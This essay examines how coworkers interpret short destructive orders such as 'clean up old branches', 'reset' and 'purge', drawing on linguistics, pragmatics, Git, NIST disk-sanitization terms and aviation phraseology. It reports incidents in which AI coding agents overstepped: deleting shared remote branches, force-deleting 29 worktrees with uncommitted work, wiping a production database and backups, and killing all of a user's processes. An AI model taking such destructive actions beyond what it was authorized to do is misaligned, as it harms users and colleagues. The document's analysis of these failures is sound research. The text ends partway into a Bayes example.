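# How "clean up", "reset" and "purge" are understood at work, and whether AI agents can learn the same defaults

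## What a short destructive order leaves unsaid

"Clean up", "reset" and "purge" are ordinary orders at work. Carrying one out usually means removing or overwriting something, but the person who gives the order seldom lists what should go. Coworkers work out the rest from shared habit and their knowledge of the project. AI agents now receive the same orders. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands or calling tools, not only by writing text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents in nearly the same way.

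Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its own agents misbehaved, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match against them, and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic doesn't give the date or the number of branches, or say whether anyone restored them, so the case illustrates the problem but can't be used to measure it.

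### Branches, local and remote

These branches belong to Git, a program that programmers use to keep the history of a project's files. Each time a programmer records a step, Git stores a snapshot of the files, called a commit. A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can try out a change without disturbing the main version. *Branches in a Nutshell*, a chapter of Git's handbook, describes a branch as a movable pointer to one commit. Creating a branch only means writing 41 bytes to a file, so programmers make them freely, sometimes several in a day. Once a change is finished, they merge it into the main version, and the leftover branches pile up.

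Teams usually also keep a copy of the project on a shared server, which Git calls a remote. Git's *Remote Branches* explains that a branch on a programmer's laptop is not automatically synchronized with the branch of the same name on the server; the programmer has to push it there before colleagues can fetch it. Deleting the laptop's branch leaves the server's branch in place. A different command deletes the server's branch, and colleagues can then no longer fetch it from there. The laptop also holds bookmarks that record where the server's branches stood when the two were last in contact, and these are also called branches. Someone who says "old branches" could mean any of these.

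Deleting only local branches is not always the safer interpretation. Work that a programmer never pushed exists only on the laptop, so deleting its branch there can remove the only convenient way to get it back, while deleting a merged branch from the server may lose nothing. A more dependable difference is that a mistake on the laptop affects the person who gave the order, while a mistake on the server can affect colleagues who never heard it.

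### What the user did not specify

The user's sentence was a directive, an utterance meant to get the hearer to do something, whatever its grammatical form. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code "Can you remove the worktree", a question, and later accepting an offer of further cleaning with "Yeah go ahead", which names no action. Both were directives, and the agent acted on them. "Clean up" is a destructive verb, meaning that carrying it out in the ordinary way can remove or overwrite something, though it can also describe harmless tidying.

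Four matters remained open in the request about branches: the operation, the targets, the permanence of the result and the authorization for it.

No Git command corresponds to "clean up", so the hearer has to choose the operation, and people who have written instructions for it have made different choices. *git-cleanup*, which the security firm Trail of Bits publishes for Claude Code, has the agent sort local branches into merged ones that can go, ones that may be related to each other, and active work to keep. Hopmann's *Automate Git Branch Hygiene with the /clean-up skill for Claude Code* describes a routine that also deletes finished local branches, but then rebases the remaining ones, rewriting them to start from the newest main version. A user who expected only deletions would find the surviving branches altered as well.

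Which branches the order targets depends here on what "old" means. The hosting service GitHub, in *Viewing branches in your repository*, defines a stale branch as one with no commits in the last three months, and advises readers to use its list of stale branches to decide what to delete. Hackney Council in London adopted the same three-month limit for its developers, but its *Managing our GitHub repositories’ branches* also explains that such branches come from unmerged features, experiments and incomplete work. Age is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone still needs a branch's contents. The two published routines rely largely on whether a branch has been merged, which can give a different result from age. A branch merged yesterday is finished but not stale, while one that its owner abandoned six months ago is stale and may hold the only draft of an idea.

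Any such rule has a program check one thing in place of what the speaker cares about, and the two can differ even when no AI model is involved. LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, ran a simple bot that deleted users' branches that had no associated pull request (a proposal to merge). In the forum thread *Active PR branches automatically deleted*, one contributor reported that all of their branches were gone and suspected that a GitHub outage had hidden open pull requests from the bot. A reply agreed that this sounded right. If so, the bot deleted branches that were still in use because it treated the lack of a visible pull request as a sign that nobody was using them.

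"Irreversible", Anthropic's word for the deletion in its example, is too strong as a general description of deleting a remote branch. Git's handbook says the command only removes the pointer from the server, which generally keeps the underlying data for a while, so an accidental deletion is "often easy to recover". Somebody still has to notice the loss before the server discards the data. Some hosting services also let users restore branches themselves. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a button that restores the branch behind a closed pull request, and Microsoft's *Restore deleted branch* says Azure DevOps users can restore a deleted branch at any time. Irreversibility is still a prudent assumption for an agent that has not checked which service it is using.

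An agent working for Gaubert, an engineer at the software company Mergify, deleted 29 worktrees, which are additional working folders for the same project, each with its own branch. The agent correctly reassured him that the branches still existed, but the folders had also contained uncommitted changes, and Git keeps no snapshot of those. "Blast radius" is a useful term here because it covers both how far an action's effects spread and how hard they are to undo. A deletion on the shared server affects the whole team but someone can often reverse it, whereas Gaubert's loss affected only him and was permanent.

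Authorization is what the person giving the order has in fact permitted, as distinct from what would serve their goal. It is also distinct from what the software allows. On GitHub, anyone with write access to a project can delete a branch whose pull request is closed or merged, whoever created it, provided that no open pull request still uses it. Hackney Council, by contrast, makes engineers responsible for removing the branches that they themselves created. In a team with that rule, a user could properly ask for the removal of their own branches and have no standing to ask for the removal of a colleague's, although the same command would work on both. (The automated permission check that Anthropic built does not accept even "clean up my branches" as permission for a batch delete.)

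### Readings, defaults and conventions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it does not fully settle what operation to perform, which target to perform it on, or how broad or destructive the operation may be. The last of these is the action's extent, which includes its permanence. A reading is an interpretation of an order that specifies the operation, target and extent. One reading of the request in Anthropic's log is "Delete the local branches that I have already merged, and leave the server alone." The agent acted on a different reading when it carried out a pattern-matched deletion on the server.

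What an order means is a separate question from whether the speaker is authorized to give it. "Delete the branch serverfix from the server" leaves little doubt about what the speaker wants, but the speaker may have no right to it. An agent that misunderstood an order needs a different correction from one that understood it but lacked permission, and an observer often cannot tell from the deletion alone which happened.

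An agent oversteps when it acts on the wrong target, or acts more broadly or destructively than the order required. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tested behavior, includes an example from use inside the company. When a process the model had started appeared broken, the model shut down all of the user's processes on that system, though stopping that one would have been enough.

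Most underspecified orders cause no trouble, because the hearer adopts a default reading when nothing in the situation points to another. Gaubert was counting on such a default. He writes that a human developer asked to clean up unused worktrees "would show you the list first". He had not asked for a list because it did not occur to him that he needed to.

Some defaults rest on a convention, a group's shared habit of reading an expression in a way outsiders could not be sure of. If everyone on a team takes "old" to mean "from before the last release", a member can say "clean up the old branches" and colleagues will know exactly which ones. A new hire, however good a programmer, would have to ask or guess, and might guess wrong. GitHub has written a similar convention into its software, which counts a branch as old after three months without a commit, a figure no one could work out from the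 word "old" alone.

### From a sentence to a command

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, context and permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model the user's sentence along with a description of the available tools and the environment. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it returns a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text, and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message.

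In the branch case, the model produced the delete command from text that included the agent's list of server branches. At some point in the agent's loop, "old" became a pattern, and the loop could continue without consulting the user. The model can ask a clarifying question at any point, but if it doesn't, the harness has to force a stop.

People misunderstood such orders long before agents existed, but a misunderstanding can now do more damage, partly because of how much agents can access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that its user could run from the terminal. An agent told to tidy a project may therefore have access to much more than the project. The harness saves copies of files before the agent edits them, so the user can undo those edits, but it cannot do the same for databases and other remote systems.

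Users also leave most decisions about how to carry out a task to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to attribute each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, on what to do, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, which include the choice of commands. A single user message set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. This division of labor is sensible for most programming work, but it is riskier with a destructive verb, because the choice of command can also determine what is deleted and how much. The user in the log, for example, had not said whether to delete on the laptop or on the server, which looks like a detail of execution.

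Speed also makes mistakes harder to catch. Gaubert's worktrees disappeared within about thirty seconds, in a loop that force-deleted every folder and so bypassed Git's usual refusal to discard uncommitted work. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a better-known case from 2026, in which an agent used a single call to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Somebody deleting branches by hand will probably notice a colleague's name partway down the list, but an agent that puts the whole list into one command gives neither itself nor anyone else that opportunity.

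Asking users to approve each command restores less of their chance to correct a misunderstanding than one might hope. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 refused it. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the result is consistent with Gaubert's admission that he came to approve requests without reading them after weeks of reliable behavior.

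When Anthropic had a model rate nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure counts calls, though, and a single call can contain a loop like Gaubert's. The danger is concentrated in a small share of actions, and short destructive orders can lead to them.

### Two questions

Anthropic's guide for users recommends thinking of the agent as "a capable colleague" to whom one gives context and direction and leaves the details. For destructive orders, this advice works to the extent that the agent shares the colleague's defaults, so we first need to know what coworkers take "clean up", "reset" or "purge" to mean when nobody elaborates. Gaubert expects that a developer would show the list first. That is plausible, but it is one engineer's expectation, which he wrote down after losing his work. People in other trades and teams may act differently,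 and people giving such orders may be wrong about what their own colleagues would do.

The other question is whether an agent can learn such defaults, and what test would show that it had. Agents do sometimes stop to ask what an order means. In Anthropic's sample, 13% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Agents also guess, and in tests by Ji and colleagues they overstepped in more than half of the runs in which they took action. A benchmark's designers must decide what an order required before they can count oversteps, and for "clean up old branches" that depends on what coworkers would have understood by it.

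## What the verbs themselves mean, in ordinary and technical use

Part of what a coworker understands by "clean up" comes from English itself rather than from the team's habits. Linguists have studied such verbs closely, and their work helps separate what a speaker specifies by choosing "clean", "wipe" or "remove" from what the hearer has to infer.

### Ending up clean and taking things away

Levin and Rappaport Hovav (1991), in *Wiping the slate clean*, compared English verbs for taking something away. "Clear", "wipe" and "remove" can all be used with both the thing taken and the place it was in, as in "clear dishes from a table", "wipe fingerprints from a counter" and "remove groceries from a bag". Of the three, only "clear" and "wipe" keep this meaning when the speaker names just the place. "Doug cleared the table" and "Kay wiped the counter" are ordinary English, but "Monica removed the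 bag" cannot mean that Monica emptied it. "Clear" and "wipe" also differ, since Doug can clear the table of dishes, but "Kay wiped the counter of fingerprints" sounds wrong to most speakers.

The two linguists trace this pattern to differences in meaning. "Clear", "clean" and "empty" name a resulting state but not a method. Someone who cleans a blackboard may erase, wipe or wash it, as long as it ends up clean. "Wipe" and "scrub" name a way of acting, and "mop" and "rake" name the use of a tool. None of these four verbs guarantees a result, so someone can wipe a blackboard and leave it dirty. "Remove" specifies even less. It means roughly "cause a thing not to be in a place", and a crew can remove snow from a road without clearing the road.

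On this analysis, "clean" basically describes a change in the thing itself, as "cool" and "dry" do, rather than the removal of something from it. Hearers infer the removal because they know how things like blackboards get clean. The evidence is mostly the authors' judgments of which sentences English allows, supplemented by examples from news reports, so it concerns what the words mean and can't show what employees do when they hear them. Still, the analysis shows that someone who says "clean the folder" has described how the folder should end up and left the hearer to work out that something must be removed, and what.

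The grammatical object also affects how much an action seems to cover. Levin and Rappaport Hovav mention an effect that linguists still debate: if someone clears dishes from a table, a few dishes may remain, but if someone clears the table of dishes, probably none do. Making the place the object suggests that the action covers all of it. "Clean the folder" could therefore apply to everything inside, whereas "remove the test files from the folder" specifies which kind of file to remove.

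"Clean up" is harder still, because its object can be either the place or the mess. People clean up a kitchen, which they keep, and a spill, which they get rid of. "Clean up old branches" could therefore mean deleting the branches or putting them in order, perhaps by renaming them or bringing them up to date. The word "old" suggests deletion but doesn't settle the question. "Clean up the customer database", on the other hand, almost certainly doesn't mean deleting the database.

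"Clean up" presupposes that something unwanted is there, whatever the object. Everyone knows that crumbs in a kitchen are unwanted, but a folder contains nothing that everyone would recognize as unwanted. A log file that is clutter to one programmer may be another's only record of a fault. A hearer who finds nothing obviously unwanted may feel pressed to find something, because the instruction makes little sense otherwise.

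The speaker also doesn't say where the unwanted material should go. Someone who clears a table takes the dishes to the kitchen, and someone who empties a grocery bag puts the food in a cupboard. Even "remove", in its everyday sense, only means moving a thing somewhere else. On a computer, there is often nowhere else to put a file unless someone has set up an archive or a trash folder, so the usual way to take it out of a folder is to delete it.

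"Reset" does not explicitly refer to removal. Bhadra, in *Verb roots encode outcomes*, argues that the use of the prefix "re-" depends on what the verb's action does to its object and on whether the resulting state permits restitution. A person who says "reset" therefore assumes an earlier state to which the thing can return, but need not say which state or mention that returning to it discards later changes. Discarding those changes is the purpose of resetting a stopwatch, but on a code branch they may include a morning's work.

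### The same words as commands

Programmers have also given several of these verbs exact technical senses. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave users' own edits alone, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask dangerous operations. It gives four examples: `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it; `git clean -xfd`; `git reset --hard`; and a forced push, which can overwrite a branch on the server. The card doesn't report how often this happens, but Git's manuals show how much a command's effect depends on the options that follow the verb.

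Git's clean command deletes files that are not under version control, starting from the current folder. "Unwanted" here means "never recorded", which describes most temporary files but also a draft that someone wrote this morning and has not yet added to the project. Git has no copy of such a draft to restore. According to Git's documentation, the command by default deletes nothing unless the user adds `-f`, and it stays out of folders that Git does not track "to avoid removing too much". It also skips files that programmers have told Git to ignore, which are often by-products of building the program but can include local settings and passwords. Each letter in `git clean -xfd` switches off one of these protections. With `-n`, the command only lists what it would delete.

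"Reset" varies even more. According to Git's manual, the reset command can change three things: the commit the branch points to, the index (the set of changes selected for the next commit), and the files on disk. Suppose a file has four versions: A on disk, B in the index, C in the latest commit, and D in the older commit the user wants to return to. A soft reset moves the branch to D and leaves A and B alone. A mixed reset, the default, also replaces B with D but leaves A on disk. A hard reset puts D in all three places. Git records the branch's previous position, so the user can recover C, but A existed only on disk and is lost. Two safer forms, `--merge` and `--keep`, abort in this situation.

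Running `git reset` without options leaves the user's files unchanged, but adding `--hard` can erase a day's uncommitted work. A colleague who says "reset the branch" hasn't specified which form they mean. The Git manual recommends the hard form for a failed merge because it "clears the mess" from the index and the files. It also erases any uncommitted edits the user made to those files before the merge.

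System administrators use "purge" to mean deleting more than "remove" does. On Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removing a package deletes the program but leaves its system-wide configuration files, so that someone who removed it by accident can reinstall it with the same configuration. Purging the package deletes those files too. Neither command deletes the settings that users keep in their home directories.

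For people who run websites, "purge" usually means discarding the contents of a cache, a store of temporary copies that lets a site deliver its pages quickly. When a visitor next requests a page, the cache fetches a new copy from the site's own server. Purging everything at once can slow a busy site while the cache refills, but no content is lost if the server still has the originals.

For disposing of disks, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives three methods of making data unrecoverable: Clear, Purge and Destroy. It is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a second revision that replaced the 2014 edition. NIST's public draft of July 2025 distinguished the methods by how hard an adversary would have to work to recover the data and whether anyone could use the disk again. According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88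 Rev.2*, written for the data-erasure company Blancco, the final edition makes the same distinctions.

| Term | Setting | What it removes or overwrites | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git clean -f` | Programming | Files that Git does not track | Tracked files; ignored files and untracked folders, unless the user adds `-x` or `-d` |
| `git reset --soft` | Programming | The branch's position only | The index and all files on disk |
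| `git reset --mixed` (default) | Programming | The branch's position and the index | All files on disk |
| `git reset --hard` | Programming | The branch's position, the index and uncommitted edits to tracked files; sometimes untracked files | Earlier commits, which a programmer can usually recover |
| Remove | Debian packages | The program | System-wide configuration files |
| Purge | Debian packages | The program and those configuration files | Settings in users' home directories |
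| Purge | Web cache | Temporary copies | The originals on the site's server |
| Clear | Disk disposal | Data in all the storage a user can reach | A usable disk, from which a laboratory might recover some data |
| Purge | Disk disposal | Data, beyond the reach of a laboratory | A disk that may be reusable |
| Destroy | Disk disposal | Data, beyond the reach of a laboratory, and the disk itself | No usable disk |

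NIST's three terms name results, much as "clean" does in ordinary English. Shredding is one technique for destroying a disk, but under the draft, a shredded disk does not count as destroyed if a laboratory could still read the pieces. The same applies to a disk with a hole shot through it. Someone can also purge an encrypted disk by erasing only the encryption key, which leaves the scrambled data in place but unreadable. According to NIST's announcement of the final edition, the guidelines no longer describe techniques in detail, apart from this one, and instead refer readers to other standards.

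### How a trade can reverse the risk

The table's three meanings of "purge" range from an action that loses nothing of value to one that nobody can undo. A web developer who asks a colleague to "purge the product images" probably wants visitors to see the new pictures. A storage administrator could respond to the same request by erasing the originals, and neither person would be misusing the word. "Reset" can mislead in the same way, because Git's default reset leaves every file in place, while NIST's draft lists resetting a device to its factory state as one way to clear it.

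People in different trades also worry about different mistakes. Programmers mostly worry about losing work, so Git's commands have protections that the user must deliberately switch off. NIST's guidelines are meant to keep sensitive data from leaking, and the usual mistake there is to erase too little. Under the draft, erasing a whole device is therefore preferable to erasing part of it, and staff who cannot erase only the sensitive data may erase all user data. Connolly quotes the final edition as recommending Purge over Clear whenever possible. Such advice is sound for a laptop about to be auctioned, but an employee who applied it to a shared project folder could do a great deal of damage. The draft makes an exception for a data-center disk that holds several customers' files, where the operator may choose to erase only the departing customer's part.

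Knowing the speaker's department helps, but it doesn't always show which meaning is intended. The same engineer may manage the cache and retire old disks. People also borrow each other's terms loosely, and a manager who writes "purge the old accounts" may not know how NIST or Debian uses the word.

### Reserving a word for one meaning

One remedy is to forbid the loose use. Aviation tried this with "take-off" after March 27, 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife and 583 people died. The controller had told the KLM crew what route to fly after take-off but had not given them permission to take off. As the plane began to roll, the first officer radioed that they were "now at take-off". The controller thought the plane was waiting in position, replied "OK", and then told the crew to stand by. The Pan American crew, still on the runway, spoke at the same moment, and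 the two transmissions interfered with each other in the KLM cockpit.

International radio phraseology now reserves "take-off" for giving, repeating or cancelling permission to take off. In all other situations, crews and controllers say "departure" or "airborne". The rule directly addresses the confusion at Tenerife, where people used "take-off" in a route description, a crew report and an instruction to wait. It is hard to establish how many accidents the rule has prevented. Fog, the blocked radio call and the captain's hurry also contributed to the crash, and airlines reformed crew training in the years that followed.

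Reserving a word for one meaning also doesn't prevent people from misunderstanding other words. At Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, a controller told the crew of a coast guard plane that they were "number one", meaning first in line to depart. The rule about "take-off" had been in force for decades, but it did not cover this phrase. The crew believed they had permission to enter the runway, and a landing airliner struck their plane, killing five of the six people on the smaller aircraft. Japan's authorities then stopped controllers from giving such numbers for a time.

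Medicine has a similar problem with abbreviations such as "D/C", which can mean "discharge" or "discontinue". The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, warns against it because staff have read "D/C" above a list of medicines as an order to stop them, when the writer meant that the patient should take them after discharge. The institute advises writing the word out. This removes the ambiguity if writers comply, but discouraged abbreviations kept appearing in handwritten orders long after hospitals banned them. Electronic ordering makes compliance easier, because a hospital can offer "discontinue" and "discharge" as separate choices.

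Both rules work within a trained group. Pilots and controllers learn the phraseology before they are allowed to use the radio, and a hospital can discipline its staff or redesign its forms. But almost anyone may type an order to an agent, including people who have never seen a list of approved words. "Clean", "clear" and "remove" are also too common for a company to keep out of ordinary messages. A rule that only some people know could even do harm. If an agent took every "purge" in NIST's sense, it would give the word its most drastic reading even when the speaker was only talking about a cache.

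Even a carefully maintained technical term can go out of date. NIST's online glossary still uses the 2014 edition's definition of "purge", which does not mention keeping the disk reusable. The 2025 draft added that to the definition. Connolly reports that the new edition also no longer accepts degaussing, which scrambles a disk with a strong magnetic field, as a method of destruction. Two specialists who learned the terms ten years apart could therefore disagree about whether a degaussed disk counts as destroyed.

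A company could still give a few words fixed meanings for its own staff, or have them choose from a menu before any permanent deletion. Either would specify the operation, and perhaps whether it is permanent, but not the target. A controller who clears a plane for take-off also names the flight and the runway, and a doctor who writes "discontinue" must still name the drug. In disk disposal, a certificate for each device identifies the target. According to Connolly, it records the manufacturer, model and serial number, as well as the method (Clear, Purge or Destroy) and the technique.

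## How a hearer fills in the rest

Most workplaces have no certificates or approved vocabulary for tidying up, yet coworkers usually understand each other. Pragmatics, the study of how hearers work out what a speaker means from the words used, offers several explanations. Theorists agree that the words alone are not enough but disagree about whether a hearer starts with a standard interpretation or works out a new one each time.

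### What cooperation lets a hearer assume

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) proposed the cooperative principle, which holds that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that moment. A contribution should give enough information but not too much (quantity), be truthful and well founded (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). Grice framed these maxims for exchanging information, but he added that the scheme must also cover "directing the actions of others". Similar expectations apply to what people do. If someone mending a car needs four screws, they expect a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A helper who deletes forty branches when the speaker wanted ten gone has likewise done more than was needed.

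Hearers use the principle to work out what speakers leave unsaid. Grice called these unstated meanings conversational implicatures. In one of his examples, a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by knew the garage was closed, so the driver can infer that it may well be open.

Hearers can reason about orders in a similar way. Suppose a programmer complains that the list of branches on her laptop is too long to read, and then asks a colleague to "clean up old branches". Deleting branches from the server would not shorten that list, so the colleague can infer that she means the ones on the laptop. She could cancel the inference without contradicting herself by adding "and the ones on the server too".

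To reach such a conclusion, a hearer needs the meaning of the words, the context and some background knowledge. Grice added that both people must have all this information, and must know or assume that the other has it. At work, this is often not the case. If the programmer complained over lunch and later typed her order to someone who wasn't there, that person wouldn't know about the complaint that made her order clear. An agent is in the same position unless the text it receives includes the complaint.

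The hearer may also be unable to infer a single answer. Grice held that when several explanations would fit, the speaker conveys only that one or another of them is true. A listener in conversation can leave it unresolved, but someone about to delete branches has to choose one.

### Orders that nobody could spell out in full

A careful speaker might hope to avoid all this inference by saying more. The jurist Francis Lieber argued in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), a book on interpreting laws and other texts, that this cannot work. He imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber listed eight things that the servant must understand although she has not mentioned them:

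- He should go at once, or as soon as he is free.
- The money is for the meat and is not a present.
- He should buy the kind of meat that this household normally uses for soup.
- It should be the best he can get at a fair price.
- He should go to the family's usual butcher or to a convenient stall.
- He should bring back the change.
- He should not add anything unpleasant or harmful to the meat.
- The meat is for the family, not for him.

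A housekeeper who recited the whole list could still be misunderstood, because each item would need explaining in turn. An editor's note in a later edition of the book gives a real example. A coroner's jury described an 1838 boiler explosion on a Thames steamer in detail, down to the half bushel of burning cinders. An English court still found the record defective, because the jury had not stated when the boiler exploded and had written that the victim "instantly died", which the court thought could mean the next day.

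Lieber concluded that people must at some point rely on common sense and good faith. But his eight points draw on different kinds of knowledge. Any new servant could use common sense to work out that the money was not a gift, but not which butcher the family uses or which cuts go into its soup, because those are facts about one house.

The philosopher John Searle argued that even the plainest literal order depends on unstated assumptions. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, quotes his example of the verb "cut". Someone told to cut the grass who stabs it with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone told to cut a cake who runs over it with a lawnmower. Searle holds that "cut" has the same meaning in both orders. What counts as obeying depends on what people take for granted about lawns and cakes, which he calls the Background. If the Background changes, so does the right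 way to obey. Where people sell strips of grass to customers who want a lawn in a hurry, slicing the grass might be what the speaker wants.

On Searle's view, someone who is told to "cut the grass" and stabs the lawn has not obeyed the order, even literally. Likewise, an agent that deletes a colleague's unfinished work when asked to "clean up the project" may have failed to do what the user asked, rather than taken the request too literally.

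Jerrold Katz held that some sentence always fully expresses what a speaker means, and that people rely on context mainly to save words. Searle had earlier defended a similar principle, but Recanati argues that, taken at face value, it conflicts with Searle's later examples. In one, a diner who orders a steak takes for granted that nobody will deliver it to his house or encase it in concrete. Such assumptions have no end, and any sentence that stated one would depend on others. Even if a perfectly explicit cleanup order is possible, nobody at work is going to write one, so the disagreement matters less in practice.

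Speakers can also exclude things they never thought about. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone says "Shew the children a game". The hearer teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice, and ruled them out, when giving the order. The natural answer is no, but the objection still seems fair. Gaubert could likewise object to losing his worktrees, even though he had not pictured a loop that would force-delete 29 folders.

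People may also change their account of what they meant once they see a bad result. Wittgenstein's example doesn't show how to tell this from a fair objection. Asking people what an order covers before anyone carries it out avoids part of the problem.

Wittgenstein accepted that people can leave some terms vague. "Stand roughly there" can work well when the speaker points to a spot in a city square, and a chalk line would add nothing. He writes that an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, not every one that he can imagine. By that standard some additions are worth making, such as "only the ones on my laptop", which takes only a few words. Vague boundaries matter more when the order is to delete something, because the hearer must either delete a branch or keep it and can't get it approximately right.

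### "Everything" and the usual case

A host who says "everyone has arrived" means everyone who was invited. Linguists call this domain restriction. The hearer takes a word like "every" to cover a limited set, which the sentence doesn't describe and the hearer infers from the situation. "Delete everything" therefore means "for every x in C, delete x", where C is the set under discussion. If the speaker is looking at the output of a failed test run, C is probably the files from that run. If the speaker is about to return a rented server, C may be the whole disk. "Absolutely everything" can widen C to include files the hearer would otherwise have kept, but C would still not include another customer's data.

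"Old branches" also depends on such a set. The word "old" gives the hearer a way to sort the branches but doesn't specify which collection to sort. In the case from Anthropic's log, the agent sorted the branches on the shared server. A user who was thinking only of the laptop would have objected to that choice even if the order had included GitHub's three-month definition of "old".

Hearers also tend to assume the ordinary version of whatever the speaker mentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* gives the example "Tom finished writing a paper and went skating", which normally conveys that he skated afterwards. Similarly, "Picasso's painting" normally means one that Picasso painted, although it could mean one he owned. Orders to delete things rely on the same habits. "Archive the logs and empty the folder" is harmless only if the steps are done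 in that order. "My branches" most naturally means the branches I created, but it could mean all the branches on my laptop, including copies of my colleagues' work.

The linguist Stephen Levinson developed a general theory of such inferences in *Presumptive Meanings* (2000). Roughly, one of his principles is that a hearer may take a simple description to refer to a stereotypical case. Another is that an unusual description suggests an unusual case. Grice had already given an example of this, in which a reviewer implies that a performance was dreadful by writing that the singer "produced a series of sounds" resembling a song, instead of writing that she sang it. So "clean up the folder" invites the usual sort of cleanup, while "see to it that nothing remains in the folder" suggests that the speaker has some special reason, and perhaps wants a more thorough job.

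### Whether the usual case comes first

Levinson holds that hearers presume some meanings by default, relying on general principles without needing to work out what this particular speaker intends in this situation. The context can override these defaults. Relevance theory, founded by Wilson and Sperber, offers a rival account. *Outline of relevance theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 1994) argues that every utterance leads the hearer to expect something relevant, and that the hearer prefers the interpretation that best satisfies this expectation. In the theory's technical sense, an interpretation is more relevant the more useful conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes. *Relevance theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) also questions whether an account of communication needs Grice's cooperative principle and maxims at all.

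The two theories were not designed for destructive orders, so applying them to "clean up" requires some extrapolation. If Levinson is right, the phrase should have the same standard interpretation across conversations, perhaps "discard the obvious leftovers and keep what people are using". Hearers would assume this interpretation unless something in the situation conflicted with it.

On the relevance account, a hearer's interpretations of "clean up" would have no common starting point. An employee told to "clean up the shared folder" when the disk was nearly full would look for large files to delete. Before a customer's visit, the same employee might move untidy files out of sight and delete nothing. After a security breach, the employee would start with stray copies of passwords. In each case the employee would reach the interpretation directly, without first considering and rejecting a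 standard one.

Levinson's account and the relevance account should differ most clearly when the situation offers little guidance. If a stranger tells someone to "clean up the folder" without explanation, the hearer would still have a default interpretation on Levinson's account, but on the relevance account no interpretation might stand out, and the hearer would have a reason to ask. Mistakes could also help distinguish the two accounts. In an office where "clean up" means moving files to an archive, hearers who begin with a standard interpretation, as Levinson's account holds, should sometimes start deleting files before they correct themselves.

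Such tests would be hard to interpret, because stereotypes can differ between groups. A team that removes merged branches from the server every Friday may have its own stereotype of a cleanup, and an observer could mistake that default for sensitivity to context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the status of default meanings as "still far from clear". Coworkers' defaults could arise in either way.

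### Doing what the words describe

A hearer can understand an order and still satisfy its wording in a way the speaker never permitted. A puzzle that the legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941 helps explain how.

Some earlier philosophers had proposed a method for drawing conclusions from orders. One describes the situation in which the order has been carried out, derives another description from it by ordinary logic, and turns that description back into an order. Hansen recounts in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* how Ross applied this method to "Post the letter". If someone posts the letter, it is also true that they post it or burn it, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The method therefore yields the order "Post the letter or burn it", which someone could satisfy by burning the letter.

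Logicians write the corresponding step for obligations as O(A) → O(A ∨ B), where O means "it ought to be that" and ∨ means "or". They disagree about whether it is a real paradox. Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the field, first called it "odd" and later "not in the least paradoxical". One defense is to read O(A) as meaning only that A is necessary for meeting all the demands on a person. Posting or burning the letter is then necessary, since anyone who posts it has done one or the other. It is not sufficient, since anyone who burns the letter has still failed to post it.

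The derived order, "post it or burn it", sounds wrong partly because it seems to permit burning. Danielsson (2008) discusses an explanation by Lindström that resembles Grice's approach. On this account, the logic is sound, but a speaker giving the most relevant information should not tell someone to do A or B unless both are permissible.

Deleting too much raises a harder problem than burning the letter, which at least fails to satisfy the original order. Someone who deletes every branch on the server has still deleted the old ones, as ordered. The extra deletions are wrong because the speaker did not permit them, and a check that looks only for remaining old branches would miss them.

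Vranas (2011) separates obeying an order from being bound by it. A person obeys "Surrender!" by surrendering, but the order is binding only if the person has a reason to surrender. A hearer can therefore know what would count as obeying an order without knowing whether to obey it.

Splitting an order into parts can also cause trouble. Hansen describes an example that the philosopher Ota Weinberger used. If someone ought to keep the window closed and play the piano, it does not follow that they ought to play the piano, because the rules might forbid playing with the window open. "Back up the database and delete the old copy" has the same structure. If the backup fails and the agent deletes the old copy anyway, it has done one of the two things the user asked for, but doing neither would have been better.

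### Two teams hear the same order

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can show how a team's habits combine with a speaker's choice of words. The figures in this example are invented.

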